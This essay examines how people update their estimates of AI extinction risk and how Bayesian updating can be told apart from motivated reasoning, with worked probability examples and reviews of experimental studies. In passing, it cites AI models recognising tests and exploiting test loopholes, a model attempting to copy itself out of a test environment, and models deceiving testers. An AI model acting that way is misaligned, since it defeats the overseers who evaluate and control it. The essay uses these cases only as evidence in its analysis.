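# Motivated Reasoning and Bayesian Updating in Responses to AI Risk Arguments

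## Bayesian updating, motivated reasoning and ideological stakes

Some AI researchers, and some of the people who run AI companies, think advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. Other researchers find this far-fetched. Someone without a settled view who hears the case for worrying can weigh the argument and change her opinion as much as it warrants. The standard model of this is Bayesian updating. Or she can reason towards the answer that suits her, usually without noticing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Most people presumably do some of each. The proportions matter because people who argue about AI often attribute each other's opinions to salary, politics or social circle, and it would be useful to know when they are right.

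### The claim, and why it is hard to judge

Extinction in the strict sense means that no living human remains. Civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, so evidence that AI could cause a collapse does not establish that it could cause extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the two outcomes separately for this reason. Extinction could also come without a collapse beforehand. The other half of the claim, permanent disempowerment, covers futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. A related term, "loss of control", is used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

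People in the field often summarise their view as p(doom), their probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Everyday usage is looser. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction and others something wider, and there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a warning that time horizons also differ and that some estimates are conditional on other events happening first. So two people who both say 10% may be estimating different things. One may mean extinction by 2100, and the other the collapse of civilisation at any date if somebody builds a superhuman AI.

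Surveys have the same problem. AI Impacts, a group that polls AI researchers, asked in a single question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half the respondents in its third poll put the probability at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the result and criticized that framing.

Even with the definition fixed, the probability of AI-caused extinction is hard to estimate. Nobody has observed such an extinction, so there is no frequency to start from. There is also almost no feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was any good, but someone who says 2% and someone who says 60% can both keep their estimates for decades without any event that clearly refutes either of them.

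Evidence on risks from future systems is indirect. It comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. Some of the laboratory evidence is quite concrete. For example, AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in the tests. But concluding from this that AI could cause extinction takes several further steps of argument, and most people cannot check those steps themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust.

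*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that some experts consider losing control of AI within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others think the probability is modest but the stakes are high enough to deserve attention. A layperson who defers to experts still has to choose which ones, and that choice can largely determine what they conclude.

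Extinction scenarios are also hard to picture as a clear story because they involve so many unknown hypotheticals, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk for years, described having this difficulty himself in a May 2023 essay. When he first heard of the risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he found the argument strong enough to take seriously but still could not picture it. One night he asked a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, how he should imagine an AI killing everyone, and the colleague answered "whirling knives."

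### What a Bayesian does with evidence

The arithmetic of updating is short. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing some piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. It is easiest to work with odds, so that 5% becomes 1 to 19 (one chance for, nineteen against). The evidence enters through its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Then

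$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Suppose a woman puts p(doom) at 5%. She reads that an AI model tried to copy itself out of a test environment, and she judges such a report three times as likely if the extinction claim is true as if it is false. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, which is 3 chances in 22, or about 14%.

The same likelihood ratio changes people's probabilities by different amounts, depending on where they started. If the ratio is 3, a reader who started at 50% should go to 75%, while a sceptic who started at 0.1% should end near 0.3%. Most surveys would miss a change that small, even though the sceptic gave the evidence as much weight as the other reader did.

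Bayes' rule takes the likelihood ratio as an input. For a medical test, researchers can estimate that ratio by counting true and false positives, but for the extinction claim somebody has to judge it. Readers may judge it differently even when they accept the same evidence, such as the finding that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A worried reader may expect this on the way to systems that deceive their overseers, and so assign a ratio well above 1. A sceptic may think that any good pattern-matcher would learn what a test looks like, dangerous or not, and so assign a ratio close to 1. Both then apply the rule correctly to the ratio they have chosen.

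Arguments are a slightly odd kind of evidence in this scheme. An ideal Bayesian would already have thought of every argument, so hearing one would teach her nothing. Real people have not, so they learn something when they discover that a case exists and survives some scrutiny. How much they learn depends on what they expected. If someone says he will argue for AI doom, a listener should expect him to select points that support it, and should become more worried only if the case is better than she expected.

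A further rule follows from the definition of probability, and people often misstate it. In a 2007 essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, since then one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI will kill everyone, put it this way: the average of the posteriors a person might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must equal her prior. In symbols, for a claim $H$ and a possible observation $E$,

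$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E).$$

Before reading anything, the woman in the earlier example gives the claim a 5% chance of being true. Suppose she thinks a report of an escape attempt has a 60% chance of appearing this year if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Overall, she then expects to see one with probability 22%. If she does, her estimate rises to about 14%. If the year passes without one, it falls to about 2.6%. The average of those two results, weighted by 22% and 78%, is 5%, her starting estimate.

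So her expected change is zero. If she expected to become more worried on balance, she ought to be more worried already. She can still guess the direction, because she has a 78% chance of a small move downwards and a 22% chance of a bigger one upwards. Upward and downward moves are equally likely only in balanced cases, such as a worked example in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025). In that example, an analyst's guesses about an unknown success rate are spread symmetrically around 1/2, and she is about to see two trials. Her estimate would rise to 2/3 after two successes (probability 3/10), stay at 1/2 after one (4/10) and fall to 1/3 after none (3/10).

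Carlsmith applies this to AI risk. His most useful point is that a person should never think it more than 50% likely that her probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If someone at 5% had a more than 50% chance of reaching 10%, her expected future probability would exceed 5% even if it fell to zero in every other case. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%.

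Carlsmith also noticed that he had broken the rule himself. In an earlier report he had put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These estimates implied that, if such systems arrived, his probability of doom would average about 8%. On reflection he expected to be much more worried than that, so the 5% was too low. Nothing in the episode suggests that he wanted a particular answer. People can depart from Bayesian reasoning simply because a distant risk does not feel real, so not every such departure should be counted as motivated.

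He adds a case in which steadily rising worry is reasonable. A passenger on a boat going down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. He thinks that one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill him, so he puts his chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. He can predict with 80% confidence that he will pass the mark, see no sign and become more worried, but his estimated chance of dying should rise only to 10%. If it jumps to 50% at that point, he has either learned something else or started with the wrong estimate.

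### Motivated reasoning

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is the classic psychological account. Kunda defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy motives, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional motives, where the person wants a particular answer. She counted reasoning under either motive as motivated, but later writers mostly use the term for the directional kind. The sections that follow do the same, using "motivated reasoning" to mean processing information in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach.

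In Kunda's account, people's wishes bias their conclusions through ordinary thinking. A student who wants to believe that he will do well remembers his successes more readily than his failures, and builds a theory about why his personality suits academic work. He does not notice that he would have remembered other things if he had wanted a different conclusion. This bias is limited because people try to construct a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. When they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

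That limit probably constrains beliefs about AI risk less than beliefs about most other subjects. Someone who failed an exam needs some effort to justify believing they passed, whereas anyone who looks can find a respectable-sounding justification, backed by credentialed experts, for a p(doom) of 1% or 90%.

Accuracy motives can reduce bias. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to defend their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, and people who expected to be evaluated relied less on ethnic stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's studies, expecting to defend a judgement reduced bias only if the expectation came before people saw the information, which suggests that it changed how they took the information in. But trying harder can backfire. People who expected to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant details about the person they were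 judging, apparently because they thought about those details more.

The desire to be right competes with other motives. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan (2016) describes one that matters a great deal in politics. People form beliefs that maintain their standing in a group whose values they share, which he calls identity protection and psychologists also call identity-protective cognition. An ordinary citizen's beliefs about climate change or gun control have practically no effect on the climate or on crime, so being wrong does her almost no harm. Disagreeing with her friends, family or congregation may harm her a lot if the question has become a sign of membership in the group. Kahan argues that politically motivated reasoning can be perfectly rational for someone in that position.

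Kahan locates the bias in the likelihood ratio. In an experiment that he and two colleagues published in 2011, members of the public read the credentials of eminent scientists and judged whether each was an expert on a disputed risk. The researchers told half of them that the scientist considered the risk high, and the other half that he considered it low. Although the credentials were the same, people's judgements of his expertise depended heavily on whether his supposed position was the usual one in their own cultural group. This may be the most worrying form of the bias for the AI debate, because so much of that debate depends on whom people trust.

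Identity protection differs from confirmation bias, in which a person's existing belief sets the weight she gives to new evidence. In a blog post on the same model, Kahan explains that a person who took the weight entirely from her prior would never change her mind, and one who took it partly from her prior would get to the truth late. In identity protection, group allegiance shapes both the prior and the weight, so it can operate even on subjects where people have almost no prior. Kahan cites experiments on nanotechnology, which few members of the public knew anything about. People who received information about it divided more along political lines than those who received none. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't guarantee open-mindedness about AI extinction risk, which is still unfamiliar to much of the public.

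The imbalance in consequences describes a voter's situation well, but it fits some other people in the AI debate less well. The beliefs of a senior engineer at an AI company, or of a legislator considering an AI bill, could change what gets built, so their errors could do great harm, though mostly to other people.

### Who has something to lose

A person has an ideological stake in a claim if their party, group, public commitments or career would suffer if it proved true or false. Political psychologists usually study party, though it may be a weak stake here because the American parties' positions on AI are still shifting. Even on older issues, party is an indirect measure. Kahan remarks that few ordinary people define themselves by ideology, and that political outlook is a rough indicator of the groups they care about.

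Career stakes are more obvious. The chart of *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks people who build or fund AI systems as having a conflict of interest. That seems fair, but it is less clear whether the conflict raises or lowers their estimates. If the extinction claim is true, governments have a reason to restrict the product, which should push an executive towards low estimates. But describing a product as dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", a remark that could both worry regulators and excite investors. Researchers whose salaries come from grants to reduce AI risk also have a stake, since they would have to look for other work if the claim were discredited.

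Public commitments can make it harder for people to change their minds, even if they have no money involved. Anyone who has published a p(doom), signed an open letter or spent years mocking the idea would find it embarrassing to reverse their position. Carlsmith cheerfully accepted that embarrassment in his essay, but others might understandably be reluctant to. Members of a movement also risk losing friends. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Scientific American reported that some of its critics think this distracts from discrimination, lost privacy and harm to workers. Both camps have causes that would gain or lose attention depending on who is right.

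Having an ideological stake in a conclusion does not show that a person reasons badly. She may have joined a movement because the evidence had already persuaded her.

People can have a directional motive without an ideology. Nearly everyone would prefer that humanity survive, and that wish alone could lower estimates of AI risk even among people with little or no interest in politics. The people who plausibly lack an *ideological* stake are those with no job in or around AI, no public record on the question, and no party or circle of friends that treats it as a test of loyalty. A good part of the general public probably still fits that description, as do some professional forecasters from outside the field, although forecasters have reputations to protect.

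Many people with no stake in the AI debate also know little about AI, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. The two don't always go together. A statistician may understand the technical arguments and have no stake in the outcome, while a party activist who heard of the issue last week may already have taken a side. Studies seldom measure stakes directly and often use familiarity as a proxy, assuming that people new to the subject have nothing invested in it. But newcomers also have reason to change their views more because more of the argument is new to them. Larger shifts among people unfamiliar with AI could therefore reflect either their lack of stake or their lack of knowledge.

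## Why the two kinds of reasoning look alike, and what can tell them apart

Suppose Maria and Tom both put p(doom) at 10%, and both read a statement in which the heads of several AI companies warn that their technology could cause human extinction. Maria thinks company heads would be fairly likely to say this if the danger were real (60%) and unlikely to say it otherwise (15%), because it is a strange thing for a business to say about its own product. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises her odds from 1:9 to 4:9 and her probability to about 31%.

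Tom suspects the warning is a bid for publicity, or for regulation that smaller competitors couldn't afford. He also thinks executives who really expected their product to kill people would keep quiet about it. He puts the chance of the warning at 40% if the danger is real and 50% if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 0.8. His odds go to 0.8:9, so his probability falls to about 8%.

Maria and Tom both obeyed Bayes' rule. They started in agreement, read the same words and ended up disagreeing. An onlooker who knew that Tom worked for an AI start-up, or that Maria worked for a group campaigning to slow AI down, might conclude that one of them was reasoning towards a convenient answer. The onlooker could be right, but Maria's and Tom's numbers would be the same either way. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, which means they predict the same data, so we can't use the data to tell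 which is correct.

Maria and Tom will also find it easy to suspect each other. Agranov and Detkova (2025), in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked people to predict how someone with a different starting estimate would respond to evidence. Participants expected the evidence to bring the other person closer to their own view, even on politically charged subjects. A Bayesian would expect the same. Maria, now at 31%, should expect a perfectly reliable test to bring Tom up to 31% on average, while Tom should expect it to bring her down to 8% on average. If more evidence arrives and neither moves much, each has some reason to wonder whether something is wrong with the other's reasoning.

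### A motivated reader with the same numbers

The economist Michael Thaler has a simple model of what a motivated reasoner does. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, starts from Bayes' rule in logarithms, so that multiplying odds becomes adding, and puts in one extra term. He applies it to judgements about whether a news source is truthful, but it works for any claim $H$ and evidence $E$:

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}+\log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}+\varphi\,\big[m(H,E)-m(\text{not }H,E)\big]$$

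The function $m$ measures how attractive the person finds each conclusion, and $\varphi$, which Thaler calls susceptibility, measures how much that attraction affects her. If $\varphi$ is zero, the last term vanishes and only Bayes' rule remains. If it is positive, she behaves as if she had received extra evidence for the answer she prefers. "Attractive" here means attractive to believe. Maria can find it attractive to believe in the danger without wanting anyone to die, because she would hate to learn she had spent ten years campaigning about nothing.

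Suppose the correct ratio for the warning is 2. A reader with no motive would go from 10% to about 18%. Maria's motive adds 0.69 to her log-odds, which doubles her odds. Tom's subtracts 0.92, which multiplies his odds by 0.4, so both end up at the same probabilities as before.

| Reader | Ratio from the evidence | Factor from the motive | Total change in odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
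| Maria, Bayesian | 4 | 1 | 4 | 31% |
| Maria, motivated | 2 | 2 | 4 | 31% |
| Tom, Bayesian | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Tom, motivated | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 8% |

A researcher who asks for probabilities before and after the warning can work out the total change in odds, but not how much of it came from evidence and how much from motive. Asking Tom for his likelihood ratio would not help much, because if he is motivated, he has probably persuaded himself that the ratio is 0.8 and will sincerely say so.

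Watching Tom respond to many pieces of evidence may also fail to show whether his reasoning is motivated. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2021) analyzes a natural model of belief with both accuracy and directional motives. He proves that every motivated reasoner in this model has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence.

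The proof is easiest to follow if the motive is present before the warning as well as after it. Suppose the evidence Tom has seen so far justifies 10%, but his motive multiplies his odds by 0.4, so he reports about 4%. He then reads the warning, gives it the correct ratio of 2, and reports 8%. An unmotivated man who started at 4% for some honest reason would also report 8%, and the two would continue to report the same probability after each new piece of evidence. In this model, therefore, comparing how different parties respond to information can't show which of them are motivated. The result also weakens defenses of the public's rationality, because finding a Bayesian explanation for a pattern of beliefs is no evidence that motives were absent.

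Little returned to the problem in a 2025 article, *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating*, which underlies the experiments in Little and Nunnari (2025), *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* On Little's account, whether a study can detect a motive depends on where the motive acts. If it affects only the prior, almost no design can detect it, because the person handles all later evidence as a Bayesian would. If it affects which information the person takes in or remembers, a study can detect it in some cases, because people can filter out unwelcome information only if they know it is unwelcome when they encounter it.

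Little and Nunnari add that motives that affect only people's priors do less harm in the long run, since people who process evidence properly should eventually converge. This is less reassuring for the extinction claim than for most political questions, because decisive evidence may not arrive in time to be useful.

### Kahan's account and the climate studies

Kahan claims that group allegiance sets the likelihood ratio. In Thaler's formula, this amounts to merging the motive term with that ratio, and Thaler describes the two theories as similar. Kahan accepts that Bayes' rule does not forbid setting the ratio this way, but he holds that reasoning aimed at truth must take it from criteria independent of what the person would like to conclude.

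He is also strict about what counts as proof of motivated reasoning. In one hypothetical example, three Democrats and three Republicans read a study of whether humans cause global warming, and all six give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Two of the Republicans had seen the study before and had already updated on it, so their beliefs don't change. The third goes from 1% to 3% confidence that humans are the cause. The Democrats had not seen it, and their average rises from about 64% to 81%. The gap between the party averages grows from 38 points to about 55, even though nobody has distorted the evidence. An experimenter who saw only the averages could report polarisation caused by motivated reasoning. Anyone who tests AI risk arguments on a mixed audience has the same problem.

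Kahan also rejects experiments that give each side a different piece of unwelcome evidence and compare how much each side changes its view, because one piece may be stronger. His preferred test keeps the evidence the same and changes what the person's group stands to lose by accepting it. If people then change the weight they give the evidence, he infers that the stake caused the change.

Many studies of climate opinion fall short of this standard. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reviewed the findings that researchers had offered as evidence of motivated reasoning and argued that most also fit people who want the right answer but trust different sources. In one study, people who were certain about global warming later chose less conservative media. They may have been looking for reassurance, or for outlets they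 considered reliable. In another, a message about the scientific consensus raised belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about the subject, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. Those Republicans may have been protecting an opinion, or they may already have had little trust in climate scientists.

Cases where people move away from a message seem harder to explain. Zhou showed Republicans one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None increased their support, and three reduced it. Druckman and McGrath explain such shifts by what they call the observer effect. Someone who overhears a knowledgeable speaker advising people with opposite interests can sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker recommends. Tom's ratio of 0.8 follows a similar logic. But Zhou attributed some of the messages to a Republican former congressman,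 and the explanation is less plausible for those because Republican readers would have to see him as speaking for the other side.

Druckman and McGrath think there is little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is common or rare. They also distinguish how well someone reasons from how accurate the resulting belief is. A video promoting a climate conspiracy made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about warming, which suggests that both groups took in the information in the same way and ended up further from the truth. Similarly, we can't tell how someone arrived at a p(doom) of 1% or 90% from the number alone.

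Kahan replies that such critics should address the studies that do manipulate the stake. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) do roughly that in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, where they object to two common designs. In one, participants read about the same research methods leading to either a welcome or an unwelcome result. In the other, they see the same information attributed to either a friendly or a hostile political source. Both designs change a participant's motive, but they also change other things that affect her judgement. For example, if she has good reason to think the earth is warming, she can reasonably see a scientist who denies it as less of an expert. Kahan's experiment on scientists' credentials is open to this objection, since participants' existing beliefs about the risks could have produced the same pattern without any wish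 to agree with their group.

Another of Kahan's experiments holds up better. Participants read about either stricter emission limits or geoengineering, a technological response that might avoid such limits, and then rated evidence of global warming. Reading about geoengineering led people who favoured free markets to rate the evidence as stronger and people suspicious of markets to rate it as weaker. It is hard to see how news about a remedy could be real evidence for warming to one group and against it to the other.

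### Trust can be motivated too

Druckman and McGrath offer distrust of a source as the explanation that doesn't involve motivated reasoning. But people can also distrust a source because they dislike its message, so distrust alone doesn't show which kind of reasoning they are using.

Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019) models this directly, using the example of a newspaper report that a politician has abused her office. A reader who likes her may not care about the newspaper, but he cannot easily go on thinking well of her and also think the report is fair, so he concludes that the newspaper is biased. Little calls the belief about the politician "core" and the belief about the newspaper "auxiliary". The reader only wants the core belief to be true, but because he needs his beliefs to fit together, that wish distorts the auxiliary one as well.

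The same analysis applies to the company heads' warning. Suppose a reader puts the probability of extinction at 10% and thinks the executives are equally likely to be sincere or to say whatever helps sales. She expects sincere executives to issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, and sales-driven ones to issue it 90% of the time in either case. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise her probability of extinction to about 17% and her probability that the executives are sales-driven from 50% to about 83%. Becoming more suspicious of the messenger is therefore partly correct updating, so a rise in distrust after an alarming message doesn't by itself show motivated reasoning.

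If she were certain the executives were sincere, however, she would be at 50%, and if she were certain they were selling, she would still be at 10%. Most of her worry now depends on her judgement of a few people's characters, about which she has hardly any evidence. She could make a small, comfortable adjustment to that judgement and worry less without ever denying the danger outright.

Little also derives how large the distortion should be. In a version of the model where a person's belief about some quantity follows a bell curve, her shift away from the Bayesian answer equals the strength of her wish at that point multiplied by the variance of her belief, which measures her remaining uncertainty. The same wish therefore has a greater effect when the evidence leaves her more uncertain. A study of Britain's Partygate scandal fits this. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*,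 used a survey that happened to be running when a video of the scandal came out, and found that even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower afterwards. He attributes the drop to clear evidence of serious misconduct and clear responsibility for it. No evidence about extinction risk is as clear as that video, so if the model is right, even a mild wish could have a large effect on p(doom).

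Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring trust before people know what the source will say. If Tom already considered the executives unreliable when they talked about sales figures or medical research, he did not invent his suspicion to escape this warning. His older distrust could still have a motivated origin, perhaps in his friends' opinions, but by then it is part of his prior, and researchers can hardly detect the motive this way.

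### What a decisive test would need

Researchers have three main ways to distinguish motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating. They can use evidence for which the correct update is known, change the motive while holding everything else constant, or give people the same information in a different order. All three are difficult to apply to the extinction claim, though the order test is the least affected.

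**A known correct update.** If participants know how reliable a piece of information is, researchers can compare their responses with the correct one. *Bayesian or biased?* compares people's final political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. Thaler's design has an even simpler standard. He gives people a message that the true answer to a question is above or below their own middle estimate, from a source that is either always truthful or always false. Since they consider both directions equally likely, the message should not change their trust in the source. If they trust welcome messages more, that points to a motive.

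For extinction, this would require a source with a known record of being right about whether AI will kill everyone, and there cannot be one. Researchers could ask about an imaginary source instead. If an oracle that is right 80% of the time announced that AI would cause extinction, someone who had put the chance at 10% should raise it to 31%. If the oracle announced the opposite, she should lower it to about 3%. But people may be more open-minded about imaginary evidence. Little and Nunnari cite work by Lilley and Wheaton in which participants updated less on information presented as fact than on the same information presented as hypothetical, particularly when it was unfavourable. An oracle question could therefore miss the bias it was meant to find.

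Researchers could also test beliefs about a related fact that has a definite answer, such as the share of AI researchers in the AI Impacts poll who gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 5% chance. Thaler's method would work on this question. It would show whether people distort evidence about what experts think, but not whether they also distort evidence about extinction itself.

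Researchers can also pay people for accurate answers when the facts are checkable. Survey respondents sometimes give an answer they don't believe to show support for a side, which Druckman and McGrath call motivated responding. Little's 2019 paper notes that differences between the parties on political facts shrink when correct answers earn money. Nobody can credibly offer such payments for correct answers about human extinction.

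A Bayesian's expected change in belief is zero, so one part of the correct update is known even for extinction. When Agranov and Detkova asked people to predict the reactions of someone who shared their prior, the predictions respected this rule. The rule also applies to Tom. If a warning is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one, then silence is more likely in a dangerous world. By his own figures, silence from the company heads should have raised his estimate from 10% to about 12%. Many people dismiss such warnings as hype, but probably few of them would have become more worried if the executives had said nothing. A person who would become less worried after either outcome violates the rules of probability, whatever likelihood ratio she claims to use.

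Researchers could test this by asking people in advance how likely they think each outcome is and how they would respond to it. Failing the test would still not prove motivated reasoning, because people can break the rule for other reasons. Carlsmith broke it because the danger did not feel real to him, and some people are bad at the arithmetic.

In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola writes that political scientists now mostly agree that a successful test has to manipulate the motive itself, but he argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly. An AI version of the geoengineering experiment might tell some free-market conservatives that the leading remedy for AI risk is private insurance, and others that it is strict international licensing. Both groups would then judge the same evidence that AI models can deceive their testers. If the insurance group found it more convincing,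 that would look like motivated reasoning. But people in that group might also infer that the danger is modest, because no insurer would cover the end of the world. The description of the remedy would then have changed their information as well as their motive, which is the fault that Tappin and colleagues find in other designs.

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to argue either that AI could cause extinction or that it could not. The assignment gives participants a reason to prefer one conclusion without giving them any evidence about AI. But the stake is small and lasts perhaps half an hour, so it may not resemble that of someone with a mortgage and shares in an AI company. Researchers can't study long-term career stakes the same way, because they can't randomly assign people to ten-year careers.

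A Bayesian who has seen two pieces of information ends up with the same belief whichever came first, even if one changes the meaning of the other. Suppose a woman reads that an AI model lied to its testers, then learns that the testers had instructed it to lie. Her estimate of the risk rises and then falls back. If she had learned about the instructions first, her estimate would hardly have moved, and she would have ended up with the same one.

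A motivated reader's final belief may depend on the order in which he sees the evidence. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction. He would give a technical report a likelihood ratio of 3, and the news that leaders of the party he opposes are promoting it a ratio of 0.5. As a Bayesian, he should end at about 14% in either order. But if he learns about the politicians first, then skims the report and retains nothing, he ends at about 5%. A researcher can test for this effect by randomly assigning people to see the same material in different orders and comparing their final beliefs. She doesn't need to know whether the ratios are right or whether AI will cause extinction. Little and Nunnari used this method on ballot measures and found an order effect when people were assigned to argue one side, but not when they saw party endorsements.

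Order effects can have causes other than motives. People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, so Little and Nunnari always put the information that might create a motive first or last. A busy reader might also skim a report from people he distrusts to save time, which would produce an order effect even if he had no wish to reach a particular conclusion. Motives that affect only the prior would not produce an order effect.

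For extinction risk, the larger restriction is on who can take part, because the test needs people who can read the evidence before they know which side it helps. Someone new to the subject can do this, but an AI company's policy chief or a full-time campaigner can usually tell which side it helps from the title. To test them, researchers would need material whose bearing on extinction is unclear at first, such as results from an AI safety test with the labels hidden until the end.

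## Laboratory experiments on political beliefs

Researchers have tried versions of all three tests on political questions such as crime, taxes and state ballot measures, where people have party loyalties and the facts are easier to check. Thaler found a clear partisan bias, while Little and Nunnari found none in one experiment and a good deal in another. These results seem to conflict partly because the experiments asked people to do different things.

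### Trust in welcome news

Thaler asked Americans to estimate various figures by giving a number that they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. In one question, they were told that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the 2016 figure. They then received a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess, and estimated how likely the message was to have come from "True News", which is always right, rather than "Fake News", which is always wrong.

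Suppose a woman guesses 56 and the message is "greater". By her own account, there is a 50% chance that the true rate is above 56. True News sends "greater" only if the rate is above 56, so she should expect that message from True News half the time. Fake News sends it only if the rate is below 56, which is also half the time. For a true rate $\theta$ and a guess $m$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{“greater”}\mid \text{True News})}{P(\text{“greater”}\mid \text{Fake News})}=\frac{P(\theta>m)}{P(\theta<m)}=\frac{1/2}{1/2}=1.$$

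Her odds that the source is truthful should therefore stay the same whether the message is "greater" or "less". The design also removes the effect of some common errors. Many people underreact to evidence, as if they multiplied the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by a fraction, but here that logarithm is zero, so underreaction makes no difference. But if she would like to believe that murders rose under Obama, she may find "greater" more trustworthy than "less".

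Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 987 people who passed his attention checks. They could win a bonus for accurate answers. On nine political topics, people with a party preference rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler got the same result from a new sample a year later.

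People also trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics, by 6 points, but not on neutral ones. This makes sense because, when someone's guess is already wrong in the direction she would like, following the true message would move her guess back, while following the false one would move it further in that direction.

Thaler let half of the participants revise their original guesses, and they followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones. This suggests they weren't simply showing loyalty to their side, since they could have done that in their first guess and would have had no reason to move further. People also spent about the same time on both kinds of message, so they don't seem to have examined the unwelcome ones for longer. Thaler concedes that people may give a hasty first guess and move towards their real, more partisan opinion when they see the question again,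 and that this is difficult to rule out.

In this design, trusting the source is equivalent to believing the claim. Thaler's averages imply that people put the odds of a message being true about a fifth higher when it was welcome than when it was neutral, and lower by about as much when it was unwelcome. For someone with a p(doom) of 10%, a distortion of that size would produce 12% or 8.5%, a change too small to notice. But after ten uninformative pieces of news, each distorted by that much, two people with opposite biases who both started at 10% would end up at about 41% and 2%. Nobody has shown that the bias accumulates like this. Thaler found it in every round of his experiment, but each round was about a different topic.

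### Analytic thinkers

Kahan has argued that people who reason well are more prone to motivated reasoning, because everyone bends evidence towards their group's position and skilled reasoners are better at it. In American surveys, the Democrats and Republicans with the most education, numeracy or scientific knowledge tend to disagree most about climate change or fracking.

In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand describe a 2013 experiment by Kahan. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and then judged whether it was a valid test of open-minded thinking. Kahan told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid when told that those who accept climate change score higher, while people on the right did so when told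 that sceptics score higher. The difference was largest among participants who had scored highest on the test.

The three researchers object here, as they do to other designs of this kind, that existing beliefs about the climate could explain the split without any loyalty to a side. They also point out that a low opinion of evidence doesn't always stop people from updating on it. In a 1987 study by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Similarly, a reader who calls an argument for AI extinction risk weak may have changed her mind more than her rating suggests, which is a reason to ask for probabilities as well as opinions of the argument.

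Their own experiments therefore measured beliefs. In the first, 501 Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each estimate they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, a signal they knew was right two times in three. Later they estimated the probabilities again. Bayes' rule determines the correct new estimate, so someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to 75%. In the second experiment, 1,004 people judged for themselves how reliable the signals were, and the researchers used those judgements to calculate the correct estimates.

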